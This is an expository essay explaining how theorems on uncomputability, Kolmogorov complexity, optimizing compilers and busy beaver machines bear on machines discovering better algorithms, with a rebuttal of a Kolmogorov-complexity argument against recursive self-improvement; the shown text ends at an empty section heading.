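# Do uncomputability results limit how far machines can discover better algorithms?

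## Programs, costs and what "better" means

Computability theory studies which tasks a computer program can carry out, given unlimited time and memory. One of its results is that no program can take an arbitrary program and always return the shortest one that does the same job. A similar limit applies to finding the fastest one.

Yet machines keep finding better algorithms. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes two results that OpenAI released on a single evening in November 2026. The first shows that the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two n × n tables of numbers grows roughly as n^ω, where ω is exactly 9/4. The second settles the same kind of question for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. For both problems, OpenAI's systems found a faster method than any human had, then proved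 that no method can have a lower rate of growth.

Some writers nevertheless think the impossibility theorems prevent machine progress. A Twitter user argued that no program can keep improving itself, because of a theorem about the lengths of programs. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* replies to that argument. The theorems and the new algorithms are both correct, and explaining why they don't conflict requires saying what a program is and what "better" and "best" mean for one.

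### Programs, universal machines and halting

Informally, an algorithm for a task is a list of instructions that a machine can carry out to complete the task. But what counts as such a list may depend on what the machine can do, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* points out. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, dealt with this by specifying the machine. His machine has a finite number of internal states and a paper tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. It scans one square at a time, and its current state and the scanned symbol determine what it writes or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next.

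Turing's first example is a machine with four states that prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, on every other square. In the first state it prints 0 and moves right, in the second it only moves right, in the third it prints 1 and moves right, and in the fourth it moves right and returns to the first. This table of rules is the program. Turing encoded the table as a 47-digit number. He also noted that adding a rule the machine never uses gives a different program, with a 58-digit number, that prints the same sequence. A single behaviour therefore has infinitely many programs, some longer than others, which leaves room to search for better ones.

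Once programs are numbers, one program can be the input of another. Turing described a universal machine, which reads the description of any other machine from its tape and then prints whatever that machine would print. An ordinary computer is a universal machine, apart from its limited memory. A compiler also takes a program as input, translates it into instructions for a processor, and usually tries to make it faster.

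Some programs finish, or halt, and others run forever. The halting problem is to tell which will happen for any program and any input. (Turing's own version asked whether a machine goes on printing digits forever; later authors recast it.) *Computability and Physical Theories* (2018) shows that no program can solve it, starting from a program X that supposedly always answers correctly. X reads the text of any program and prints "halts" or "does not halt" according to what that program would do when given its own text. A second program, P, runs X on whatever text it receives and then does the opposite, looping forever if X prints "halts" and stopping if X prints "does not halt". When P is given its own text, X is wrong about P whichever answer it prints, so X cannot exist. The function that X was meant to compute is therefore called uncomputable, which means that no single always-halting program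 computes it correctly on every input.

The words "single" and "every" are essential to that definition. Suppose a program tries one combination after another of positive whole numbers x, y and z, and of exponents n from 3 upwards, and stops if it finds xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. Running it can never show that it will run forever, but Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s does. So people can settle particular cases of the halting problem, sometimes after three and a half centuries of work, and software now settles many easier ones automatically. The halting theorem rules out a general method, which is why *Computability and Physical Theories* says the job "will never become routine".

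### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal machine. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, give the definition in one line. With U for the machine and |p| for the length of a program p in bits, it reads

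K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }.

A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because the eighteen-character Python program `print("0"*1000000)` produces it. A record of a million coin flips, written as zeros and ones, almost always has high complexity. There are 2 to the power 1,000,000 possible records but fewer than 2 to the power 999,980 programs shorter than 999,980 bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one record in a million has a program more than twenty bits shorter than the record itself. For nearly all the others, the best available program amounts to "print the following" and then the whole record.

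A string can have low complexity without showing any visible pattern. The first million binary digits of π look like coin flips and pass ordinary statistical tests for randomness, but a short program calculates them.

The value of K(x) also depends on the choice of machine or, equivalently, programming language. The dependence is limited, because a program in one suitable language can run in another with a translator added, and the translator's length doesn't depend on x. Andrei Kolmogorov, who gave the definition in 1965, doubted that anyone could identify one language as the right one. But Bauwens and colleagues recall that he expected reasonable choices to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, so the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is well defined for practical purposes. For very short strings, the difference between languages can be much larger than K(x)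 itself.

### Four costs

K(x) measures only program length. By this measure, a program that takes a billion years to print its answer is better than one that is one bit longer and finishes at once. People who want better algorithms usually judge them by some other measure, and at least four are in common use.

The first measure is program length. The second is instruction count, the number of elementary steps that the processor carries out. In a straight-line program, one without loops or branches, this equals the number of instructions in the text. With loops it can be much larger, because a short loop can run a million times. Some researchers count only multiplications and ignore additions, for good reason. Theorists mostly study how the running time grows with the size of the input, leaving out constant factors.

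A program can gain on one of these and lose on another. Suppose the task is to calculate the two numbers ac − bd and ad + bc from four given numbers a, b, c and d, which is how one multiplies complex numbers. The direct way takes four multiplications, one subtraction and one addition, six operations in all. The alternative is to compute

p = c(a + b), q = a(d − c), r = b(c + d),

and then p − r, which equals ac − bd, and p + q, which equals ad + bc. This takes three multiplications and five additions or subtractions, so eight operations. The second program is longer and has the higher instruction count, but it saves a multiplication. Whether that makes it better depends on prices: it wins once a multiplication costs more than three additions. On a modern processor, with numbers of ordinary size, the two operations cost about the same and it loses. If a, b, c and d are each thousands of digits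 long, a multiplication costs far more than an addition and it wins easily.

That is the reason for counting multiplications. In 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba used a close relative of this trick to multiply long whole numbers. His method cuts each number into two halves and uses three products of half-length numbers, where the school method uses four. It then computes each of those products in the same way, and so on. Doubling the length therefore multiplies the work by three instead of four, so the running time for n-digit numbers grows like n to the power 1.585 instead of n². For short numbers, the extra additions make Karatsuba's method slower than the school method.

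An algorithm's growth rate can also improve by too little to notice in practice. The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero, and for decades theorists conjectured that the time needed grows essentially like n². In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson (2026) recounts that in October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams lowered the exponent to 1.9992, with the crucial idea coming from an Anthropic model. This refuted the conjecture, on which a good deal of theory rested. But for a list of a billion numbers, the lower exponent reduces the running time by less than two percent, before allowing for any constant factors the new method may add, so the method may well be worse in practice than the one it replaces.

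### Better, best, and known to be best

Finding a better program, finding the best one, and knowing that it is the best are three different tasks. The recent history of the Fourier transform illustrates the differences.

In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, which handles n samples in about n log n steps. It was far better than the obvious method, and for sixty years nobody could beat that rate of growth or prove it unbeatable. Cook (2026) notes in *Faster Fourier Transform* that n log n is provably the best possible for sorting methods that compare items, and many people supposed that the Fourier transform was similar. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that takes on the order of n (log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is 10⁻¹³. Cook called the result amazing but of "absolutely no practical value, for now". For a trillion samples, the formula implies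 a saving of less than one part in a trillion. The algorithm is still better when measured by rate of growth, and it left open how much better an algorithm could get.

The November result answered that question. The minimum number of operations grows like n (log n)^(1/2), up to a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of log n. The proof gives a method that achieves this growth and shows that no method can do better. The operations counted are the gates of a linear circuit, each of which forms a weighted sum of two values that are already available, as Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*. The count leaves out the time a real computer spends moving data in and out of memory, so an algorithm can be the best possible in this model and still run slowly on a phone.

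A search can also find the best program without showing that it is the best. Suppose someone wants the shortest program that prints a particular string x and halts, whose length is K(x). They can run all programs in parallel, a few steps of each in turn, adding longer programs over time, and keep a record of the shortest one that has so far printed x and halted. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) notes that this produces better and better upper bounds on K(x). After some finite time the record holds the shortest program, but some shorter programs will still be running. Ruling them out requires knowing that none of them will ever print x and halt, which is the halting problem again. No general method can confirm that the search has reached the shortest program, because K is uncomputable.

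Whether uncomputability limits the discovery of better algorithms must therefore be judged separately for each theorem. The answer depends on whether the theorem rules out finding a better program, finding the best one, or knowing that one has the best. It also depends on which cost is being measured, and on whether the theorem is about all programs at once or the particular program somebody wants to improve.

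Compilers improve code in phases, each of which applies one kind of rewriting, and the result depends on which phases run and in what order. *Beyond the Phase Ordering Problem* (2024) proves that finding the globally optimal code over a set of such phases is undecidable, meaning that no procedure that always halts can do it for every program. The proof puts an arbitrary program in front of a short calculation that the compiler knows how to speed up, so that finding the optimal code would also reveal whether the first part halts. The theorem is about finding the best code for every program, so a compiler can still speed up the short calculation without knowing whether the run will ever reach it.

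Other theorems bear more directly on finding better programs, because searching for an improvement requires recognizing one. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no procedure that always halts can accept every improvement to a program and reject everything else. It also proves that exhaustive testing can reliably find an improvement among a finite list of proposals if each test has a fixed time limit and "improvement" means a better score within that limit.

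## What the uncomputability theorems rule out

### Why no program computes K

Suppose a program C takes any string x, always halts, and prints K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A programmer could use C to build a searcher that goes through strings in order, shortest first, and runs C on each. The searcher stops at the first string x for which K(x) is at least n, a number the programmer chooses, and prints that string.

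The search must succeed, because there are infinitely many strings and only finitely many programs shorter than n bits. So the searcher prints a string that no program shorter than n bits can print. But the searcher is itself a program, made up of C, a few instructions for the search, and the number n. Only the last part grows with n, and it grows slowly. Writing n in binary takes about log₂ n bits, and twice that is enough to also mark where the number ends. If C and the instructions take 10,000 bits and n is a million, the searcher is about 10,040 bits long, yet it prints a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, and it follows from assuming that C exists. So C doesn't exist, and K is uncomputable.

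The argument is a repaired version of an old paradox that Bertrand Russell credited to the Oxford librarian G. G. Berry. The phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters" has fifty-seven letters, yet it seems to define the integer it describes. In English, one can blame the contradiction on the vague word "definable". The argument replaces defining an integer with printing a string with a program, which isn't vague, so the contradiction must come from C.

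The proof still works if C prints a number that is sometimes far below K(x), as long as the number never exceeds K(x) and is arbitrarily large for some strings. So no program can even compute lower bounds on complexity that are always correct and grow without limit.

### Approaching the shortest program from above

Upper bounds on K(x) are much easier to find, because the parallel search through all programs produces them. After every program of up to t bits has run for t steps, let K_t(x) be the length of the shortest one that has printed x and halted. If none has, let K_t(x) be the length of a program that contains x and simply prints it. K_t(x) never increases as t grows, and it equals K(x) once t exceeds both the length and the running time of the shortest program that prints x.

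The number of improvements is also limited. If x is a million bits long, the record starts slightly above a million bits and each improvement removes at least one, so there can be only about a million improvements. For the first million binary digits of π, the record would eventually drop to the length of a short program that calculates π, leaving little room for further improvement.

No general method can determine when to stop the search. Suppose a program could calculate from x a stage w(x) by which the record was certain to have reached its final value. Running the search to that stage would then give K(x), so K would be computable, which it is not. Any waiting time that a program can calculate is therefore too short for some strings.

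So the uncomputability of K doesn't stop a machine from finding shorter programs. This crude search eventually finds every shorter program, including the shortest. In practice the obstacle is computing time, even for cleverer schemes such as Leonid Levin's universal search. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, the length of about a dozen characters of text.

### Chaitin's theorem and certificates of optimality

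No program can tell when the search is over, and Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that mathematicians working within a formal system cannot prove it in every case either. A formal system is a collection of axioms and rules of deduction whose proofs a program can list and check. The standard example is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, which is strong enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics. For every formal system that proves no false statements, there is a constant c such that the system cannot prove "K(x) > c" for any string x.

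Chaitin's proof uses another searcher. This one generates all the proofs of the system in turn, stops at the first that concludes "K(x) > c" for some x, and prints that x. Its length is a fixed number of bits for the axioms, the rules and the search, plus about 2 log₂ c bits for the number c. When c is large enough, this total is less than c. If the searcher found a proof, a program shorter than c bits would print x, so the proved statement would be false. Since the system proves no false statements, it has no proof of "K(x) > c" for any x, and the searcher runs forever.

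This leaves a huge gap between what is true and what is provable. The statement "K(x) > 900,000" is true of nearly every record of a million coin flips, but if c for ZF is 10,000, ZF can't prove it for any of those records.

An optimality certificate is a checkable proof that no better program exists within a stated class. Chaitin's theorem rules out certificates when "better" means shorter, the class is all programs, and the best one is longer than c bits. Other certificates are still possible. If the class contains only programs that print x within a million steps, one can run every shorter program for that long, and the record of those runs is a certificate, though perhaps an enormous one. That is why time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is computable. Chaitin's theorem also doesn't apply to OpenAI's lower bounds for matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform, which are certificates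 of optimality for how the number of arithmetic operations grows with input size.

### Rice's theorem and full employment for compiler writers

Anyone who replaces a program with a better one needs to know that the new program does the same job. Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, shows that no always-halting procedure can decide this for every program, or decide any other non-trivial property of what programs compute. A property of what programs compute is one that two programs always share if they give the same output on every input, such as "sorts every list correctly" but not "is under a hundred lines long". It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

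To prove Rice's theorem, take any non-trivial property of what a program computes, and suppose that a program which loops forever on every input lacks it. (If the looping program has it, use the opposite property.) Some other program G has the property. Now take any program P and any input w, and write a new program Q that first runs P on w, discards the result, and then runs G on Q's own input. If P halts on w, Q gives the same outputs as G, so it has the property. If P runs forever, Q never reaches G and behaves like the looping program, so it lacks the property. A procedure that decided the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

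Giving the same output as a particular program on every input is a non-trivial property, so no algorithm can check in general whether two programs are equivalent. Martin Steffen, who teaches a course on compilers, notes that no procedure can decide for every piece of downloaded code whether it is harmful, so the makers of virus scanners keep databases of known viruses and add new ones as they appear.

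For compilers, the result is jokingly called the full employment theorem. Pereira's lecture slides, *Introduction to Code Analysis and Optimization*, define a perfect optimizing compiler as one that turns every program into the smallest program with the same behaviour. The smallest program that prints nothing and never stops is a single line that jumps to itself, `L: goto L`. A perfect compiler would turn all programs with that behaviour, and only those, into this line, so compiling a program would show whether it prints nothing and never stops. By Rice's theorem, no method can decide this for every program, so no perfect optimizing compiler exists.

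Compiler writers get their job guarantee from a further step: for every optimizing compiler, there is a better one. Let C now be a compiler that always halts and never changes what a program does. Since C isn't perfect, there must be a silent, endless program N that it fails to shrink to `L: goto L`. Define a new compiler by

C′(P) = `L: goto L` if P = N, and C′(P) = C(P) otherwise.

C′ does as well as C on every program and better on N. The same step then improves C′, and so on without end.

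This guarantees very little progress. The new compiler improves one program, which does nothing forever, and adds an extra comparison to every other compilation. Steffen calls such patches "very fake and useless". The proof also gives people no advantage over machines, although Steffen still concludes that nobody can automate the improvement of compilers in a meaningful way, and that smart compiler writers will therefore always be in demand. He describes the proof as non-constructive because it doesn't provide N, but a version of Turing's trick does. In this version, N runs C on N's own text. If the result is `L: goto L`, N prints a word and stops. Otherwise it loops forever. C can't turn N into `L: goto L`, because N would then print a word and C would have changed its behaviour. N therefore loops forever without printing anything, and C fails to reduce it to `L: goto L`. A short script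 can write N from the text of C, build C′, and repeat the process forever without any compiler writer.

Useful improvements to compilers are general rules, such as deleting code that can never run. The full employment theorem gives no information about how many good rules remain or how fast anyone will find them. It would be equally true if compiler optimizations added 40 percent a year to computing power, or nothing. Pereira quotes an estimate by Todd Proebsting of the University of Arizona that they added about 4 percent a year, which doubles speed every eighteen years, while hardware added about 60 percent.

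### Problems with no fastest program

Every string has a shortest program, even if nobody can identify it. With running time, there may be no best program at all. Manuel Blum proved this in 1967 with his speed-up theorem. Choose any computable amount of speed-up, for instance an exponential one. Then there is a function f, whose only values are 0 and 1, with the following property. For every program that computes f in T(n) steps on input n, another program computes f in T′(n) steps, where

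2^T′(n) ≤ T(n)

for all but finitely many n. If the original takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on some large input, its replacement takes at most 1,000. The replacement has an exponentially faster replacement of its own, and the sequence never ends.

Blum built f for this purpose. Let all programs be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let h be the function that starts 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, where each value is 2 to the power of the one before. To define f(n), the construction considers every program i, for i up to n, that answers on input n within h(n − i) steps. It picks the lowest-numbered one it hasn't picked before and makes f(n) different from that program's answer. If there is none, f(n) is 0. Every picked program therefore gives a wrong value for f. A program i that computes f is never picked, so it takes at least h(n − i) steps on all large inputs n.

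Suppose a programmer has a finite table showing which of the first k programs the construction catches, and on which inputs. Computing f(n) then only requires running the programs from number k upwards, for at most h(n − k) steps each. Each increase in k removes roughly one exponential from the running time, so any program for f is slower than one with a long enough table. However, no general method can fill in these tables. Blum also proved in 1971 that no procedure can turn every program for a function into one that is much faster on nearly all inputs.

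The problems in Blum's theorem are artificial. Nobody wants the values of f for their own sake, and every program for f eventually takes longer than any fixed stack of exponentials. Familiar problems can't have speed-ups on this scale. For example, multiplying two n × n tables takes at least n² steps to write down the answer, while an exponential speed-up of the school method would take only about 3 log₂ n steps. Milder endless improvement may still occur in ordinary problems. There may be no single method that reaches the exponent ω exactly, which is why its definition allows an arbitrarily small margin.

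### One procedure for all programs

The uncomputability of K, Rice's theorem and the impossibility of a perfect compiler have the same logical form. Each denies that one procedure A works for all programs P. In symbols, what they deny is

∃A ∀P: A is right about P.

It follows that every procedure gets some program wrong. In fact, it must get infinitely many wrong, since a programmer could correct finitely many errors with a table. But these programs vary from one procedure to another, and in the usual proofs the program is built from the procedure itself, as N is built from C. It doesn't follow that there is one program that every procedure gets wrong.

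The uncomputability theorems don't rule out a program that correctly answers a single question or any finite set of questions. Any given program either halts or runs forever, so either a procedure that always prints "halts" or one that always prints "does not halt" is right about it. Likewise, some program correctly prints the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) for every string x of up to 1,000 bits, because it could contain a table of all the answers. There may be no proof, however, that a particular table is correct.

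A compiler may still be able to improve a particular program, even though no compiler produces the best code for every program. Pereira's slides include a small C program that uses a loop to add the cube of 2 a hundred times and then prints the total. The compiled version has no loop and simply loads the number 800 and prints it. The compiler could do this without solving the halting problem because it only had to work out what one simple loop does.

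The theorems also don't rule out proving that a particular program is the best. Chaitin's theorem comes closer to doing so, since it gives true statements that a particular system can't prove. But it leaves open what one can prove about programs shorter than c bits, and a stronger system may have a larger c. How soon the difficult cases begin is partly an experimental question, which a large group of amateurs and professionals has been investigating.

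### How small an undecided program can be

In 1962 Tibor Radó asked how many steps a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can run on a blank tape before halting. The maximum is S(n), the busy beaver function. It is uncomputable, because anyone who could calculate S(n) could tell whether any such machine halts by running it for S(n) steps. A machine that was still running after that would never halt.

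Individual values of S can still be proved. S(1) to S(4) are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1963 Radó called the situation for S(4) "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a proof of that value twenty years later, and in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5). By then Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. In 2024 an online collaboration, most of whose contributors had no academic position, proved that no five-state machine that halts runs longer, so this number is S(5). *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof.

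There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines, but only 181,385,789 if inessential differences are ignored. The proof runs these through a series of deciders, which are procedures that always halt and that each determine whether the machines in some family halt. Most deciders try to show that a machine never halts by finding a set of situations that includes every one the machine will reach and none from which it can halt. The deciders failed on thirteen machines, and each of those needed its own proof. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a loop. No known method could classify another of them until Xu (2024) proved, in *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number*, that it never halts. The proof assistant Coq checked the whole argument. According to *TMBR* (2026), BusyBeaverWiki's monthly digest of the field, contributors finished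 translating the proof into a second proof assistant, Lean, in July 2026, and did most of the translation with the AI model Claude.

S is uncomputable, but S(5) has been proved to be 47,176,870. We can therefore run every five-state machine for that many steps and check whether any has halted with a certain string on its tape. If none has, no five-state machine produces that string, and any six-state machine that does has the fewest possible states.

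With six states, the running times are already far larger. The longest-running machine known to halt, which a contributor called mxdys found in June 2025, takes more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. Here 10↑↑3 means 10 to the power 10 to the power 10, a stack of three tens, so the number is a stack of tens whose height is another such stack. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) reported that nobody could physically write it out in standard notation. Another six-state machine may run even longer before halting. Brubaker explains in *why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra* that the longest running time remains unknown as long as nobody has determined whether some machines halt.

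The best known of these machines is Antihydra, and BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* describes it simply. The machine starts with the number 8 and a counter at 0. At each step, it adds 2 to the counter if the number is even and subtracts 1 if it is odd, then increases the number by half of itself, rounded down. It halts if the counter ever reaches −1. The numbers begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, and the counter goes 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9, 11. If odd and even numbers turn up as randomly as coin flips, the counter rises by half a point per step on average. After about 275 billion steps it was above 137 billion, and a random walk would have less than one chance in 10 to the power 28 billion of falling from there to −1. So Antihydra almost certainly runs forever, but nobody has proved it. The question is closely related to an old open problem of Kurt Mahler's about the powers of 3/2. A perfect optimizing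 compiler would have to determine whether Antihydra runs forever and, if so, replace it with `L: goto L`.

The number of undecided six-state machines is nevertheless falling fast. BusyBeaverWiki gives 1,326 at the end of December 2025, 999 at the end of August 2026 and 608 on October 30, counting machines whose fates are known to be linked as one. The number fell more in September and October than in the previous eight months, and BusyBeaverWiki attributes much of September's progress to AI solvers. The uncomputability of S doesn't rule out deciding all the remaining machines.

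Somewhat larger machines can test famous conjectures. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 25-state machine that halts only if it finds an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, which would refute Goldbach's conjecture. In September 2026 Joseph Shunia presented a 120-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. The proof of the hypothesis in November 2026 showed that this machine never halts.

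For some larger machines, ZF can't settle whether they halt. One such machine lists all the proofs in ZF and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZF can't prove that it does. ZF therefore can't prove the value of S(n) when n is at least the number of states in that machine. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) gave the first explicit machine that ZF can't prove runs forever, with 7,910 states. By August 2025 the smallest known example had 432 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists four smaller machines from October 2026, three of them made or checked with the help of AI models, and the last has 215 states. The first value of S that ZF can't prove is therefore in the range S(6) to S(215). Aaronson has conjectured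 that it comes no later than S(20).

The 215-state machine also gives a rough idea of the constant in Chaitin's theorem. Its table has 430 entries, and each takes about ten bits to specify a symbol, a direction and the next state, so the machine takes about 4,300 bits to describe. A program that looks for proofs of "K(x) > c" in ZF would be longer, because it has to recognize statements about K, but probably not many times longer. If so, ZF can't prove that a program longer than roughly a page of text is the shortest possible.

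## The argument that a program cannot build something more complex than itself

Chaitin's theorem limits what anyone can prove about shortest programs, but another argument uses shortest programs to limit what a machine can build. According to this argument, a program can't print anything much more complex than itself, so it can't print a more intelligent successor. If that were right, recursive self-improvement, in which a program writes a better program that then writes an even better one, would be impossible.

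The suspicion behind the argument is old. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, recalls that the belief in an indefinitely self-improving AI had come to be called the "bootstrap fallacy", and that half a century of attempts to build one had failed. Kolmogorov complexity makes the suspicion precise enough to test.

### Four premises and a conclusion

*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes the argument from the Twitter user @atroyn, the Anton of the title. In numbered form, it is roughly this:

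1. Intelligence is the ability to predict the world correctly from the available information.
2. Every program that makes predictions has a Kolmogorov complexity.
3. A program that predicts better has a higher Kolmogorov complexity than one that predicts worse.
4. A program can't output a program whose Kolmogorov complexity is higher than its own.
5. Therefore no program can output a better predictor than itself, and recursive self-improvement is impossible.

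Anton says that K is uncomputable but treats this as unimportant. That is fair, since the argument only needs K to have a value, whether or not anyone can calculate it. The conclusion also follows from the premises, but premise 3 is false and only premise 4 is close to being a theorem.

### What a program can print

Suppose a program p runs without any input, prints the text of a program q, and halts. Take the shortest program that prints the text of p, which is K(p) bits long, and add an instruction to run that text. The result is a program that prints q, so

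K(q) ≤ K(p) + c,

where c is the length of the added instruction and is the same for every p and q.

Premise 4 is wrong because it leaves out the constant. Peter de Blanc gave a counterexample in 2008 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, and McCabe (2008) quotes it in a reply. In the counterexample, a machine outputs a copy of itself that differs only in having a model number one higher. Its descendants are all different, and only finitely many machines are no more complex than the original. So some descendant must be more complex than the original, and the machine that output the earliest such descendant has output something more complex than itself.

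This doesn't get a program very far, because the constants don't add up from one generation to the next. If p₁ prints p₂, p₂ prints p₃ and so on, a single program can contain p₁, the number n, and an instruction to repeat the step until it reaches the nth program. So

K(pₙ) ≤ K(p₁) + 2 log₂ n + c.

The same bound applies to the memory of a single program after n steps, since the contents depend only on the program and n. A million generations can add at most about 40 bits. Adding 1,000 bits would take about 2⁵⁰⁰ generations, a number with 151 digits. So in practice, a program with no input and no source of randomness can add very little to the complexity it starts with.

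That restriction still allows programs to produce very intricate things. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms, one estimate of how many have ever lived on Earth. The program makes them compete and prints the winner. The winner could be far more intricate than anything the programmer could design, but its Kolmogorov complexity is hardly higher than the program's, because the rules of the competition determine which organism wins.

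### Better predictors can be simpler

A reader commenting on *Contra Anton* compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them. The other stores the ball's starting position, its velocity and the strength of the Moon's gravity, and calculates a parabola. The second program is simpler but predicts better, so premise 3 is false.

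Mistakes can take many bits to describe. The post's example is a reasoner that updates its beliefs perfectly, starting from the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses that shorter programs can express. That prior is uncomputable, but a fairly short program can approximate it. A worse reasoner makes different errors for each set of observations, and a program that behaves exactly like it has to reproduce them all. Yudkowsky points out that adding random bits to a program also raises its Kolmogorov complexity. Adding several megabytes of false data makes it both more complex and worse at predicting.

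Anton defends premise 3 by saying that if a simpler program predicted as well as p₁, then K(p₁) wouldn't have been the minimum for that level of intelligence. But K(p₁) is the length of the shortest way to express p₁ itself, mistakes included, not the minimum for its level of intelligence. A quite different program might predict just as well and be far shorter.

Some readers of the post think Anton assumed that p₁ is the simplest program at its level. Let m(s) be the lowest complexity of any program whose predictions score at least s. Since m(s) can't go down as s goes up, a program that beats the simplest program at some level is at least as complex as that program. This weaker version of premise 3 is true, but software that people write is almost certainly nowhere near the minimum. By an argument like Chaitin's, nobody could prove that a long program is at the minimum. If p₁ is well above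 the minimum, the bound on K allows it to write any better program of lower or equal complexity, so a million-line program could write the best predictor that fits in a million lines without violating the bound.

The minimum can also be surprisingly low. Suppose the score comes from an automatic test with a time limit. A short program could test every program of up to a billion bits and print the one with the highest score. That program's complexity is then at most about the length of the test plus a few instructions, even if its text is a billion bits long. The search is impractical because there are about 2 to the power of a billion candidates, not because the best one is too complex for a simple program to print.

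### Running time, copies and input

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it is a poor measure of what people want from an intelligent machine. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned Go by playing against itself. After one game of self-play it plays very badly, and after 10²⁰ games it would be extremely good. Yet the two trained networks have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity, because a program can produce either one by running the training from the beginning, and the two programs differ only in the few characters that set the number of games. The source code is no substitute for the stronger network in practice, because 10²⁰ games would take too long to run.

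McCabe makes a similar point about quantity. A billion personal computers are not much more complex than one, since a description of one and the number "a billion" is nearly enough to describe them all, but their capacity for thinking is much greater. Most people would say a program had improved itself if it copied itself onto a billion machines, or rewrote itself to give the same answers a thousand times faster, even though it had gained almost no complexity.

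Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a system that improves itself in this way. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and a measure of usefulness. It searches for a proof that rewriting some part of its code would be useful, and makes the change when it finds one. If the machine runs without input, its initial code determines every later version, so complexity hardly rises, yet each rewrite is a proved improvement. Finding such proofs for changes that matter may be very hard, but not because of the bound on K.

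Real programs also receive input, which makes the bound much looser. McCabe notes that the complexity of the output is at most the sum of the program's complexity, the input's complexity and a constant. A camera or an internet connection can supply more bits in a day than the program contains. An interpreter, which runs any program it receives as data, is short and has a fixed complexity, but the programs it runs can be arbitrarily complex. McCabe concluded that the input to any real device is so complex that "the whole issue is moot".

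### When a predictor must be complex

The best support for Anton's side is a theorem by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers programs that read the beginning of an endless sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next symbol. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Complexity means the same for a sequence as for a string, and K(p) is now the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses as p. Legg proved that any predictor p which learns every sequence of complexity up to n satisfies

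K(p) > n − c.

The proof builds a sequence on which p is always wrong. A program runs p to get p's first guess and prints the opposite symbol. It then gives p that symbol, prints the opposite of p's next guess, and continues this way forever. This program consists of p and a few extra instructions, so the sequence it prints has complexity at most K(p) + c. If p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must have complexity above n, so K(p) + c > n.

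Together with the bound on what a program can print, this gives an impossibility result. Suppose a program of ten million bits, cut off from all input, rewrites itself over and over. No successor will learn every sequence of complexity up to eleven million bits, however much time and memory it has, unless the number of generations is absurdly large. Legg also found that for n above some limit, which he put at about 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and machine, no one can prove that a given predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. He wrote that work on very general predictors would therefore have to become mainly experimental at some point.

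How much this matters depends on which sequences are hard to learn. A sequence can be very complex yet easy to learn. If a random string of a million bits repeats forever, the sequence has a complexity of about a million bits, but a short program that looks for repetition will learn it after seeing the string a few times. The program doesn't need to contain the million bits because it gets them from the data.

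Legg also proved that one fixed, short predictor learns every sequence that some program can print in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for the nth symbol, beyond some point. After seeing n symbols, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, and uses the first one whose output matches those symbols to predict the next. Any sequence that it fails to learn must repeatedly break the time limit as n grows. For the 300th symbol, the limit is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps. No physical process could keep producing such a sequence, so nobody will ever need to predict one. But the short predictor is useless in practice, because it would have to run more than 10⁹⁰ programs to guess the 301st symbol. The obstacle is again time, and a more complex predictor may be better because it is faster.

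In Legg's construction of a predictor that does learn every sequence of complexity up to n, almost all of the required complexity consists of answers to the halting problem. Apart from a few instructions, the predictor contains a single number of about n bits, which is how many programs of up to n bits go on printing forever. It runs all the programs in parallel and uses the number to determine when it can stop waiting for the rest.

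### Complexity is not ability

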